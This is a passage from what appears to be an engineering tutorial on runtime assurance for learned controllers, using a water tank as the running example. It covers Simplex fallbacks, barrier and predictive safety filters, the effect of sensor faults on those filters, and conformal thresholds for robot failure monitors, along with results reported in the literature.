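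The tutorial also describes event-triggered learning, in which a program updates its process model only when the current one is no longer accurate enough. The trigger works much like a fault detector, but if a tank leaked, the program would learn to control the leaking tank, whereas a diagnosis program would send a technician to the leak. The tutorial's section on controller tuning mentions similar methods, which detect a change in the system and retune the controller without checking whether something has broken.

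The fault-detection community, by contrast, mostly treats learning as a way to build better detectors. Yet the two fields share some mathematics, including Willems' fundamental lemma, published in 2005, which both the tutorial and Ding and Li discuss. By this lemma, one sufficiently varied record of a linear plant's commands and readings contains all the plant's possible behaviour, since any other short record is a combination of pieces of the first.

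On the tank, each piece can contain a command, the current reading and the next reading. Two healthy pieces are (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.9). Twice the first plus the second is (2, 1, 1.9), so a valve opening of 2 at a reading of 1 should lead to a reading of 1.9. A predictive controller can use such predictions to choose the opening. A leak of 1 would instead produce (2, 1, 0.9), which a fault detector can reject because no combination of the two healthy pieces gives it.

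The record must be varied enough for either purpose. If all the data come from a noise-free tank under u = −0.8 y, every piece is a multiple of (−0.8, 1, 0.5). The healthy piece (2, 1, 1.9) from a retrained controller would then look like a fault.

*Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) combines the two fields, using an observer to estimate a drone's sensor and actuator faults. It subtracts the estimated sensor error from the reading, corrects the command for the estimated actuator fault, and passes the corrected signals to a learning-oriented controller. As the estimates converge, the effects of the faults disappear from the loop. Until then, the outcome depends on how well the controller tolerates the remaining error, which is hard to calculate for a neural network. The method also needs measurements that distinguish the faults from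 one another, which a single level sensor on the tank would not provide.

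## Checking and overriding a learned controller's actions

A learned controller that handles every situation its designers tested may still command a dangerous action in one they didn't test. A supervisor can guard against this by checking each action before it reaches the actuator. Engineers call this runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it splits the control system in two. The learned part is designed for performance, while a simpler part passes on safe actions and changes or replaces unsafe ones. The simpler part doesn't depend on the learned part's inner workings, so engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof each time they retrain the network. The US Air Force's automatic system for pulling fighters out of a dive works the same way, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller.

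### Obeying a limit now and later

A process can be within its limits even when no control action can keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall yet but can no longer stop in time. They call the states that are currently within the limits the constraint set. The safe set is the smaller group of states from which the controller can keep the process within those limits.

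A slow valve on the tank illustrates the difference. Suppose the valve can close by at most 2 points a second and the level is 15 cm above its desired value, within the limit of 20 cm. The table shows what happens if the valve then starts closing at full speed.

| Time | Level if the valve was 10 points open | Level if the valve was 12 points open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 s | 17.5 | 18.5 |
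| 2 s | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| 3 s | 18.9 | 21.6 |
| 4 s | 18.0 | 21.4 |

With the valve 12 points open, the controller cannot prevent an overflow, so a supervisor that monitors only the level would intervene too late.

The supervisor needs a property called forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if a process that starts in the set never leaves it. If the set also lies within the limits, it is safe. Its size depends on the controller and on what the actuators can do. If the valve can move instantly, as in the original tank model, every level up to 20 is safe, because an opening of 4 points or less holds the level at or below 20 (0.9 × 20 + 0.5 × 4 = 20).

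### Switching to a verified fallback

The Simplex architecture is the oldest form of runtime assurance. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they were running. Lui Sha described it in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), his doctoral student, writes that it combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

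Simplex combines the learned controller, a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that decides which controller acts. On the tank, the fallback could be the rule u = −0.8 y. The monitor predicts the next level from the learned controller's proposal and switches to the fallback if the prediction is above 20. This is safe if the model is exact and the reading is correct, because the fallback halves any deviation and can therefore recover from every level up to 20.

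Suppose the level is 18 and the learned controller outputs an opening of 8 points. The next level would be 0.9 × 18 + 0.5 × 8 = 20.2, so the monitor switches to the fallback. The fallback moves the valve to 14.4 points below normal, and the level drops to 9.

The fallback only has to keep the process safe, not do the learned controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. The switching rule is harder to design, and engineers have to do it for each application. One option is real-time reachability, in which a program works out, within the computing time available, where the process could go next.

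The learned controller can only use states from which the fallback can recover, and only those that engineers have been able to certify. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to enlarge the usable region by giving a mobile robot several fallbacks and switching safely among them. During operation, the program calculates the safe regions for the current conditions. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and when a controller trained by imitation was driving it.

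### The barrier filter

Simplex replaces the whole action, even if a small change would do. A safety filter looks for the smallest sufficient change, and the most common kind uses a control barrier function. This is a formula h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the tank with a fast valve, it can simply be the distance to the limit:

h(x) = 20 − x

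At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (u − u_des)²

subject to h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − s) h(x(k))

Here u_des is the action the learned controller requests, and s is the decay factor, between 0 and 1. With s = 0.2, the distance to the limit may shrink by at most a fifth each second. At a level of 18 the distance is 2, so a second later it must be at least 1.6, which puts the level at 18.4 or lower. Solving 16.2 + 0.5 u = 18.4 gives u = 4.4. The filter reduces the requested 8 points to 4.4, whereas Simplex would have closed the valve and nearly halved the level.

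For any level x, the same calculation gives

u ≤ 8 − 0.2 x

If the learned controller keeps commanding more, the level follows x(k+1) = 0.8 x(k) + 4. It rises towards 20 but never exceeds it.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the decay factor as a tuning parameter. When the factor is 1, the filter only checks that the next state is safe. On the tank, it would allow 7.6 points and let the level reach 20 in one second. Values near 0 make the filter intervene early and gently.

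Finding a valid barrier function can be difficult. With the slow valve, 20 − x is no longer valid. At 15 cm with the valve 12 points open, the filter would require an opening of at most 5, but the valve can close only as far as 10 in the next second. The function would have to include the valve's position as well as the level. Schoellig and colleagues note that barrier functions are generally hard to construct for nonlinear processes.

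The fault detector's observer must receive the filtered command, because that command moves the valve. If the observer instead received the learned controller's request of 8 points while the filter held the valve at 4, the residual would settle at −4, as if the tank were leaking 2 cm a second.

### The predictive filter

A predictive safety filter avoids the need for a large, precomputed safe set by planning a way out at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one that can work with any reinforcement-learning algorithm. For the tank with the slow valve and a plan of four seconds, the problem is:

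minimise (u(0) − u_des)² over the planned openings u(0), u(1), u(2), u(3)

subject to

- x(0) = the present level
- x(i+1) = 0.9 x(i) + 0.5 u(i)
- every planned level is at most 20
- the valve moves by at most 2 points a second
- the plan ends in a terminal set, a small region that engineers already know to be safe

The engineer can define the terminal set as all states with the level at or below 20 and the valve at most 4 points open, because holding the valve there keeps the level below the limit permanently.

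Suppose the level is 15, the valve is 10 points open, and the learned controller would leave it there. The next level would be 18.5, still below 20, but the valve could not then close fast enough to keep the level from reaching 20.7 a second later. The filter instead closes the valve to 8.8 points. Under this plan, the level just reaches 20 after three seconds and then falls. The filter applies only the first action and makes a new plan a second later. A three-second plan would have allowed only 8 points, because the valve would have to be down to 4 sooner. Longer plans give the learned controller more freedom but take more computing.

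If the program can't find a new plan, it carries out the rest of the last one, which still leads to the terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger's full method also handles a process model learned from data. Because the prediction becomes less certain further ahead, the filter tightens the limits for later steps. The guarantee holds with a probability that the designer chooses. They demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without overshooting, starting with little data.

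These guarantees still depend on the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution because it allows temporary breaches of the limits at a penalty. It steers the process back to states where the original filter works. A short breach may be acceptable for a temperature limit with some reserve, but if a tank overflows, bringing the level back down does not undo the damage.

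### Computing cost, freedom and guarantees

Schoellig and colleagues compare both filters with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the system can still avoid them. The table also includes Simplex.

| Method | Work before operation | Work at each step | Freedom for the learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Verify the fallback and the region it can recover from | A check of the proposed action | Limited to the fallback's certified region |
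| Reachability | Compute the safe set on a grid | Look up a stored value | Close to the most that is possible |
| Barrier filter | Find a valid barrier function | A one-step optimisation | Usually less than with reachability |
| Predictive filter | Find a small terminal set | Optimise a whole plan | Grows with the length of the plan |

The grid makes reachability analysis impractical for large systems. With 100 grid points per quantity, the tank's level needs 100 points, level and valve position together need 10,000, and a machine with six quantities needs a trillion. The predictive filter instead does its computation while the process is running. Standard software reliably solves the filter's planning problem for a linear process with simple limits, but for a nonlinear process it may not find the best plan, or any plan, in time.

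All four methods offer essentially the same guarantee, that the process stays in the safe set as long as the model and the state are correct. They differ in how large that set is and where the computing load falls. None protects against a wrong model unless the designer adds a margin. For example, if the tank's valve factor is 0.55 instead of 0.5, the barrier filter lets the level settle at 20.95 even with a healthy sensor.

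### A filter with a faulty sensor

Suppose that the tank's level sensor reads 5 cm low and the barrier filter uses the same sensor as the learned controller. The filter now allows an opening of 8 − 0.2 (x − 5), or 9 − 0.2 x. If the controller keeps pushing, the level follows

x(k+1) = 0.8 x(k) + 4.5

and settles at 22.5, while the sensor shows 17.5. According to the display, there are still 2.5 cm to spare. (The calculation leaves out the independent float switch, which would close the inlet at 15 cm.)

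The damage depends on the decay factor. The last column again assumes that the controller keeps pushing.

| Decay factor | Opening allowed at 0 cm | Opening allowed at 18 cm | Real level if the sensor reads 5 cm low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 7.6 | 24.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5.6 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 4.4 | 22.5 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

A permissive filter allows larger valve openings when the tank is low, but it relies more on the level reading. At a decay factor of 0.1, the formula no longer depends on the level, and the filter becomes a fixed cap of 4 points on the valve, which no sensor fault can change. This works only because the tank drains by itself, so a fixed opening leads to a fixed level, whereas a balanced pole has no fixed setting that is safe in this way.

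Giving the filter its own sensor removes the shared fault, though two identical sensors may still fail together. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate computing systems may also fail together and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensing instead.

### How the alarm threshold sets the filter's limit

Fault detection can restore the guarantee without a new sensor. The tank's observer, with a gain of 0.4, turns a slowly growing bias b into a residual of 0.2b. With an alarm threshold of 1.5 cm, the bias can reach 1.5 / 0.2 = 7.5 cm before the alarm sounds.

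If the sensor reads b too low and the filter uses a limit of L, the real level settles at

L + 0.5 b

To keep the level at or below 20 with b = 7.5, the engineer has to set L to 16.25. If the alarm sounds, the program caps the valve at 4 points until a technician has checked the sensor. The cap keeps the level below 20 without using any reading, so it's also safe if the detector misidentified the fault and the tank is really leaking.

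A threshold of 2.5 cm gives fewer false alarms but can miss a bias of 12.5 cm, so the limit has to come down to 13.75 cm. The false-alarm figures below come from the earlier calculation for residual noise of 0.5 cm.

| Threshold | False alarms | Largest bias it can miss | Filter's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 cm | 233 a day | 7.5 cm | 16.25 cm |
| 2.5 cm | One in 20 days | 12.5 cm | 13.75 cm |

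Reducing false alarms therefore reduces the operating range by 2.5 cm. If the filter must also keep the level below the float switch at 15 cm, both limits drop by another 5 cm, to 11.25 cm and 8.75 cm.

A better detector reduces this trade-off. The cumulative-sum test from the earlier section also gives one false alarm in 20 days, but it adds up any residual beyond 0.5 cm, which corresponds to a bias of 2.5 cm. If the sensor drifts by 1 cm a minute, the alarm sounds at a bias of about 3.3 cm, and the filter's limit can be about 18.4. However, this test is also more sensitive to model errors.

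The calculated biases and limits assume an exact model, no noise and a drift slow enough for the program to respond before the bias grows much further. If the valve's factor is 0.55, holding the valve about 4 points open adds nearly 0.4 cm to the residual, so almost another 2 cm of bias goes undetected. With Gaussian noise, the limit holds only with some probability. A sudden fault of 25 cm sets off the alarm at once, but the filter must not act on that first false reading.

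A slow drift is the worst case among the faults that stay hidden. The observer's equations show that any bias that never pushes the residual past 1.5 is at most 7.5 cm, however it develops. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound of this kind for linear systems in general. The bound applies to deliberately falsified sensor signals, so it covers accidental faults too. The largest undetected error in the estimated state grows linearly with the threshold, and a filter stays safe if its margin covers that error. For a process that is unstable by itself, no margin is large enough unless a separate local controller stabilises the process first.

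### Guarantees when the state is uncertain

The tank calculation is one case of the broader question of what a checker can guarantee when it cannot observe the true state. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) answer it with two theorems in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. Their draft contains proofs but no tests on a plant.

The first theorem says when a safety guarantee survives any change of controller, including a replacement in the middle of a run. It needs three things:

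- Every action passes through the check. A rule that relaxes the check when the network reports high confidence would break this condition.
- Before operation, engineers have shown that the permitted actions and the fallback keep the process safe, apart from a small remaining risk.
- The check identifies a whole set of permitted actions, and the probability that this set contains any unsafe action is small.

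The probability of breaking a limit during the run is then at most the probability that the design proof fails plus the probability that the checks fail. Some checks, like the tank's filter with its lowered limit, are fixed calculations that cover every state in an estimated range. Such a check fails only if the true state lies outside that range. If this happens in at most 1 run in 1,000, and the design proof fails in at most 1 in 10,000, the total risk is at most 0.0011 per run.

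The condition on the whole set is needed because testing actions one at a time is not enough. Suppose a statistical test wrongly passes an unsafe action 5 per cent of the time, and the controller proposes alternatives until one passes. If all the proposals are unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that one passes is 40 per cent after 10 tries and 92 per cent after 50. This can happen even if the controller is not exploiting the test, because planners that generate many candidates work this way by design.

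The second theorem sets a limit on every checking method. Earlier, a slow sensor drift and a growing leak gave identical readings. Suppose the reading is 15 and the residual is −1. Either the tank leaks 0.5 cm a second and the level is 15, or the sensor reads 5 cm low and the level is 20. An opening of 10 points would bring the level to 18 in the leaking tank, but to 23 with the faulty sensor. Since the data are the same in both cases, a checker that allows this opening in 95 per cent of leaks also allows it in 95 per cent of sensor faults.

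In general,

risk + lost usefulness + distinguishability ≥ 1

Risk is the probability that the checker permits an unsafe action in the dangerous case, and lost usefulness is the probability that it forbids a safe action in the harmless case. Distinguishability measures how much the data differ between the two cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. If distinguishability is 0.3, a checker that permits the opening in 95 per cent of leaks must also permit it in at least 65 per cent of sensor faults.

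Engineers can still run such a process safely. They can show in advance that the dangerous case will not occur, perhaps because the sensor cannot drift 5 cm between calibrations. Or they can permit only actions that are safe in both cases, which on this tank means openings of up to 4 points. If no such action exists, the fallback has to take over. The filter limit was lowered to 16.25 by the same reasoning, so that it permits only actions that are safe for every bias the detector could have missed.

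For learned controllers, the hardest requirement is that the uncertainty estimate must hold whichever controller is in charge. Wan and colleagues point out that an estimate calibrated on one controller's normal operation doesn't necessarily meet this requirement. On the tank, a model error measured only for small valve movements would not cover a retrained policy that makes large ones. Engineers can therefore avoid repeating the safety proof after retraining only if they have tested the plant well beyond what the old controller did.

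### Barrier filters built for faults

Several designs add a margin for sensor errors to the barrier condition. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that such a margin keeps the process within the original safe set if errors in the estimated state are small enough, but only within a wider set if they are larger. A very large margin, however, makes the command change drastically with tiny changes in the state. In a simulation in *Sensor-Based Safety-Critical Control Using an Incremental Control Barrier Function Formulation* (2024), the process left its limits under an ordinary barrier filter when the sensor bias varied over time. The robust version kept the process within its limits, though the changing bias could still make it oscillate.

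*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (2024) instead considers a list of possible sensor faults and looks for an action that is safe under all of them. Such an action may not exist. If one sensor shows a balanced pole leaning left and another shows it leaning right, no single push is correct for both readings. The method trains a neural network as a barrier function for which an action that is safe under all the listed faults does exist.

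Another approach is to intervene only when something goes wrong. In *Barrier Pairs for Safety Control of Uncertain Output Feedback Systems* (2022), a fault detector estimates how close the process is to its limits, switches control to a safety controller when necessary and later returns it. The detector's delay therefore becomes part of the safety calculation, as it did for the tank.

*A Unified Framework for Attack-Resilient CLF-CBF Quadratic Programs for Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (Rajabinezhad and Zuo, 2026) handles corrupted actuator commands by adding a correction that adapts during operation. The method returns the process to the original safe set in finite time, whereas many robust filters guarantee only an enlarged set whose size depends on the disturbance. The corruption needs no known maximum but must grow no faster than exponentially. As with Wabersich and Zeilinger's recovery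 method, the process may leave the safe set first, so the method cannot be the tank's only defence against overflow.

### Rapid switching

Repeated intervention can wear out equipment and upset the process. Suppose the tank's monitor returns control as soon as the fallback has lowered the level, and the learned controller keeps commanding 8 points. The level drops to 9, climbs back to 19.7 in four seconds and triggers the fallback again. The valve then swings by more than 20 points every four or five seconds. Engineers call this rapid back-and-forth movement chattering. Requiring the fallback to run for a minimum time, or lowering the level at which the learned controller may resume, slows the cycle but keeps the fallback in control for longer.

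Filters can chatter too, because noise in the reading changes the largest action they permit. On the tank, 1 cm of noise changes the permitted opening by 1.8 points at a decay factor of 1, but by 0.2 points at 0.2. An observer may smooth the reading, but its corrections can cause the same problem. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which uses an estimate with bounded error to guarantee that the true state stays safe, reports excessive chattering from these corrections at the edge of the safe set. Allowing for a larger correction than the actual one helped prevent the chattering but reduced the operating range.

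### A fallback that needs the broken part

The tank's learned controller, barrier filter and fallback all act through the same inlet valve. If that valve jams, even a correct command has no effect, and the guarantee no longer holds because it depends on a working valve. As with reconfiguration, the fallback then needs another actuator, such as the drain.

*Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) describes how to keep a process safe when some of its control inputs are compromised. The engineer first identifies which inputs someone could compromise, then constructs a safe control law that uses only the others. The detector checks only for interference that could push the process out of the safe set, so it can ignore harmless disturbances.

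A partial fault is harder to notice because the fallback still works, only less well. With the slow valve at 10 points and the level at 15, closing by 2 points a second kept the level below 19. If wear slows the valve to 1 point a second, the level reaches 20.2 after two seconds from the same state. The safe set has shrunk, so a monitor that uses the old one will switch to the fallback too late. The diagnosis program therefore has to report actuator faults to the monitor as well as to the technician, and it has to find them before the monitor needs the fallback.

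### Limits nobody wrote down

A filter enforces only the limits its designers give it. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) show in *When are safety filters safe?* that a barrier filter can satisfy its constraint while other parts of the process drift without bound. For example, a filter might hold the tank's level down by opening a drain into a second tank, which then overflows because the formula doesn't include the second tank's level. They also derive conditions under which the whole state stays bounded.

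In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands that would not cause a collision but made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of its travel budget. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed its mission 44 per cent of the time, as often as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission was still possible raised this to 73 per cent. The results show that a controller can pass every driving-safety check and still fail its mission. They don't show how often a learned planner would make such mistakes, because Tsai and Hariri injected the faults into a rule-based planner in the main test.

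## Detecting when a learned controller is outside its competence

A learned controller can stay within every limit that its safety filter enforces and still perform badly. Suppose an unfamiliar pattern of demand leads the tank's policy to hold the valve 2 points too far closed, and the level settles 10 cm too low. The barrier filter protects only the upper limit, so it passes every command, and the residual stays at zero because the tank responds as the model predicts. If the policy instead keeps commanding more than the filter permits, the level gradually rises to the edge of the safe set, where a small sensor error is enough to cause an overflow. The supervisor therefore has to monitor the controller as well as the plant.

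### Signals that a policy is in difficulty

The earliest signal is the distance between the current inputs and the training data, because a program can compute it before the policy acts. The T-squared statistic measures this distance for a few measurements. For camera images, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests several alternatives, including random network distillation. This method trains one neural network to copy the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, on data from successful runs. Their outputs match on familiar inputs but usually differ on unfamiliar ones. However, policies often cope with unfamiliar inputs, so using distance alone causes many false alarms.

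Mohammadi and colleagues compared several copies of each residual network to detect when the network was outside its training range. The same check works on an ensemble (a set of copies) of the policy. If three copies of the tank's policy agree at a level of 3 cm but command valve positions of −12, −7 and −1 at 15 cm, the training data evidently did not determine what to do at 15 cm. Running several copies takes a lot of computation, which is partly why Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison.

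Some robot policies draw each action at random from a learned distribution, so a program can sample one policy many times. The samples can spread widely even when the policy is working well, since a robot may pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) therefore sort the samples into cells and compute the entropy of their distribution over the cells. If 32 samples split evenly between two cells, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the cells are. If they scatter evenly over eight cells, it is 3 bits, which suggests that the policy has no clear plan.

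A controller that plans with a learned process model offers another signal, the difference between each prediction and the next measurement. The model's average error on recorded data is a poor guide to this difference. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors accumulate over long predictions and that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. For example, suppose the controller compares 20 equally good plans, and the model's prediction for each has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The plan that looks best will, on average, look 1.9 cm better than it is.

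Falling control performance is the most direct signal but often a late one. Possible measures for the tank are the average distance from the desired level over the last minute and the share of commands that the safety filter has to change.

Engineers can also train a classifier on successful and failed runs to predict whether the present run will fail. Training requires examples of failure. A robot laboratory can collect these by letting a robot drop objects, but the owner of a chemical plant can't let the plant fail to collect data.

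Many monitors take their input from inside the policy's network. Römer and colleagues found that this worked significantly better than using raw images, because the policy has already learned to ignore irrelevant detail. But it also creates a common-cause failure, because if the policy's network discards a relevant detail, the monitor never receives it.

### Choosing a threshold from successful runs

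Each of these signals needs an alarm threshold, but nobody has a formula for how a neural network's scores vary in healthy operation. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from recorded runs without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution.

Robot tasks end in success or failure, but a tank runs continuously, so the engineer first has to define a run. For continuing tasks, Römer and colleagues suggest defining success as staying within a tolerance of the target. Let a run on the tank be an eight-hour shift, and let the score be the average distance from the desired level over the last 60 seconds. The steps are then:

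1. Record nine successful shifts and note the highest score in each. Sorted, they are 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.6 and 3.4 cm.
2. Choose the acceptable probability of a false alarm in a shift, here 20 per cent.
3. Multiply the number of shifts plus one by the probability of no false alarm, and round up. This gives 10 × 0.8 = 8.
4. Use the eighth-lowest score, 2.6 cm, as the threshold.

The highest score of a tenth successful shift is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. It must rank first or second to exceed 2.6, which has a probability of 20 per cent. If the level was steady before the policy began holding the valve 2 points too far closed, the score passes 2.6 after about 24 seconds, when the level is already 9 cm too low.

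Lower false-alarm rates need more data. With nine shifts, the threshold for a 10 per cent false-alarm rate is the highest score, 3.4. A 5 per cent rate needs at least 19 shifts. The cumulative-sum test on the tank's residual gave one false alarm in 20 days, or one in 60 shifts. A conformal threshold with that rate needs at least 59 successful shifts, because it relies on recorded runs instead of assuming Gaussian noise.

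The stated rate is also an average over all the sets of nine shifts the engineer might have recorded. About one set in 14 would give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 40 per cent.

If a score normally rises and falls during a task, a threshold that follows its average course can be tighter than a constant one. The guarantee still holds if the engineer computes the average from one group of runs and calibrates the threshold on the largest deviation from it in each run of a second group. Setting a separate limit for every moment gives earlier alarms but loses the guarantee, because a long run has many chances to cross a limit.

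### What the guarantee assumes and leaves out

The calculation assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the ten scores is equally likely. This holds if all the shifts come independently from the same conditions. It fails if the engineer calibrates in summer and runs the tank in winter, or if someone retrains the policy in between. It also fails if a novelty score was learned from the same runs that set its threshold, because those runs will get novelty scores that are too low. Römer and colleagues acknowledge this but used one set of runs for both purposes, because it worked well in their experiments and avoided collecting more runs.

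The method puts no limit on missed failures. The threshold of 2.6 is calibrated only on successful shifts, so it would be the same if every failed shift scored 2.0 and the monitor missed them all. Even a monitor that produced random numbers would meet the false-alarm guarantee. Römer and colleagues note that bounding missed failures would require failure data. Such a bound would also apply only to failures like those in the data.

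Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, studied what happens when a failure monitor is used in conditions that differ from those it was calibrated in. They applied SAFE, an existing monitor that predicts failure from a policy's internal signals, to policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They added objects to the scene or reworded the instruction, ran the policy again, and included these runs in the monitor's training and calibration data. The new runs don't restore exchangeability, but they bring the calibration data closer to the conditions of use.

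On a real robot arm, this raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 with one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another. F1 combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. With the first policy, however, an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, more than any monitor in the test. A constant alarm gets a high F1 score when failures are common, as here (about 58 per cent of runs), because F1 does not count the successful runs that a monitor correctly leaves alone. Still, the low scores show how much a monitor's performance can drop in unfamiliar conditions.

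### Tests on robots

Römer and colleagues tested their monitor, FIPER, on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table). FIPER raises an alarm only when, over several recent steps, the inputs are unfamiliar and the sampled actions also have high entropy. The table gives averages over the five tasks for FIPER and four earlier methods. The last column shows what share of the time allowed for the task had passed when the first alarm came, counting only the failed runs that each method detected.

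| Signal | Failures detected | False alarms | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from clusters of familiar inputs | 99% | 76% | 9% |
| Improbable inputs (a score by Xu and colleagues) | 55% | 16% | 35% |
| Unfamiliar actions | 43% | 20% | 34% |
| Successive plans that disagree | 52% | 17% | 42% |
| FIPER | 92% | 35% | 30% |

FIPER offers the best balance, but it raises false alarms in a third of successful runs, which is too many for most factories. FIPER and the method in the first row also used a threshold without the guarantee, while the other three methods used a threshold that had the guarantee. With a conformal threshold that followed the average score, FIPER detected 72 per cent of failures with a 16 per cent false-alarm rate, and the first alarm came at 47 per cent of the time allowed. This rate still exceeded the calibration target of 1 to 10 per cent because many test runs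 took place in unfamiliar conditions.

On the real robots, FIPER detected every failure, with false alarms in 30 per cent (three of ten) of the successful rope runs and 7 per cent of the successful chair runs. Each task had only 20 test runs, and the rope result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Römer and colleagues also chose the settings for every method that scored best on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

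Xu and colleagues tested monitors on four simulated tasks and two real ones, in which a two-armed robot folded a towel or wiped up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes correctly passed. A constant alarm would score 50 per cent. The best monitor in each setting averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. Users should expect lower accuracy, because they cannot know in advance which monitor will do best. When calibrated only on familiar conditions, some monitors flagged nearly every successful run of the real robot in an unfamiliar setting. Those runs were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms were justified.

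The methods also differ in computing time. In their tests, checking whether successive plans agree took 1.45 seconds per step because it needs 256 sampled plans, while their score took 0.04 seconds. On the tank, a delay of 1.45 seconds would be almost half the three seconds the level takes to pass 20 cm when the valve is jammed 20 points open.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to predict a failure before the robot acts. One network learns from successful and failed runs to estimate the risk of failure from the current image. A second predicts how the first network's internal description of the scene will change after the planned action, and the monitor computes the future risk from that prediction. When Liu and colleagues gave the second network an action from a different run, balanced accuracy in simulation fell from 76 to 67 per cent, so the prediction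 does depend on the action.

ReAP raises an alarm if either risk passes its threshold. If each threshold allows 10 per cent false alarms, the two together can cause up to 20 per cent. FIPER requires both signals before raising an alarm, which keeps the limit at 10 per cent.

Liu and colleagues ran ReAP live on a real robot and later scored other monitors on the same recordings. The table shows balanced accuracy.

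| Monitor | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 71% | 90% | 80% |
| SAFE | 69% | 89% | 68% |
| Improbable inputs | 65% | 89% | 63% |
| FIPER | 51% | 76% | 80% |

FIPER did little better than a constant alarm on the cloth task, although it was the best method in its designers' own tests. A monitor's performance on one task is therefore weak evidence of its performance on another. In addition, ReAP and SAFE learned from failed runs, which FIPER does not use.

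The hardware results don't separate detections from false alarms. A balanced accuracy of 80 per cent could mean that ReAP detected every failure but raised false alarms in 40 per cent of successful runs, or that it detected only 60 per cent of failures and raised no false alarms. A second measure, which rewards early alarms, implies that in the failed runs ReAP detected on the plates and cubes, the first alarm came on average between 16 and 27 per cent of the way through. ReAP's calculation adds only about 14 milliseconds to each of the policy's decisions.

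All these figures measure time from the start of the run. An engineer who has to fit detection and response into the time before an accident needs to know how much time remains after the alarm, and an alarm at 30 per cent of a run may come before or after the robot has dropped the block. Liu and colleagues also recorded the alarms without stopping the robot, so the test does not show how many failures an intervention would have prevented.

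### One alarm with several possible causes

The experiments by Xu and colleagues included three very different disturbances. In simulation, they moved a camera up by 10 cm in the middle of a run. On the real robot, a person pulled the towel away after the first fold, and in another test the robot had to wipe with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. Although the monitor reduces each disturbance to a single number, the moved camera resembles a sensor fault, the pulled towel is a change in the process, and the green towel is an unfamiliar but healthy situation.

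The misaligned camera, the pull and the green towel call for different responses. A technician has to realign the camera, and every action that relies on it is suspect until then. After the pull, the robot can often carry on, since its training data included some recoveries. The green towel requires no hardware repair, and the only question is whether the policy can handle it. Monitoring results doesn't identify the cause any more specifically. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup, perhaps because the position estimate was out of date, the grip was unsuitable or the movement came too late.

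### Adding the plant's residuals

Plant residuals can separate some of these causes because they test the hardware regardless of what the policy commands. Suppose the tank has two level sensors and an inlet flow meter, and the policy uses sensor 1 to control the level. The four residuals are those in the fault signature table. Residual A compares the two level sensors, B compares the measured inflow with the command, and C and D come from observers that use sensor 1 and sensor 2, respectively.

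| Situation | Unfamiliar input | Plant residuals | Control performance | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor 1 reads 10 cm low | Yes, the level readings disagree | A and C | Good according to sensor 1, poor according to sensor 2 | Switch to sensor 2 |
| Tank leaks | Perhaps | C and D | Slightly worse | Send a technician |
| New desired level, and the policy copes | Yes | None | Good | Continue, and save the data for retraining |
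| New desired level, and the policy does not cope | Yes | None | Poor | Switch to the fallback controller |
| Familiar conditions, but the policy chooses badly | No | None | Poor | Switch to the fallback, then examine the policy |

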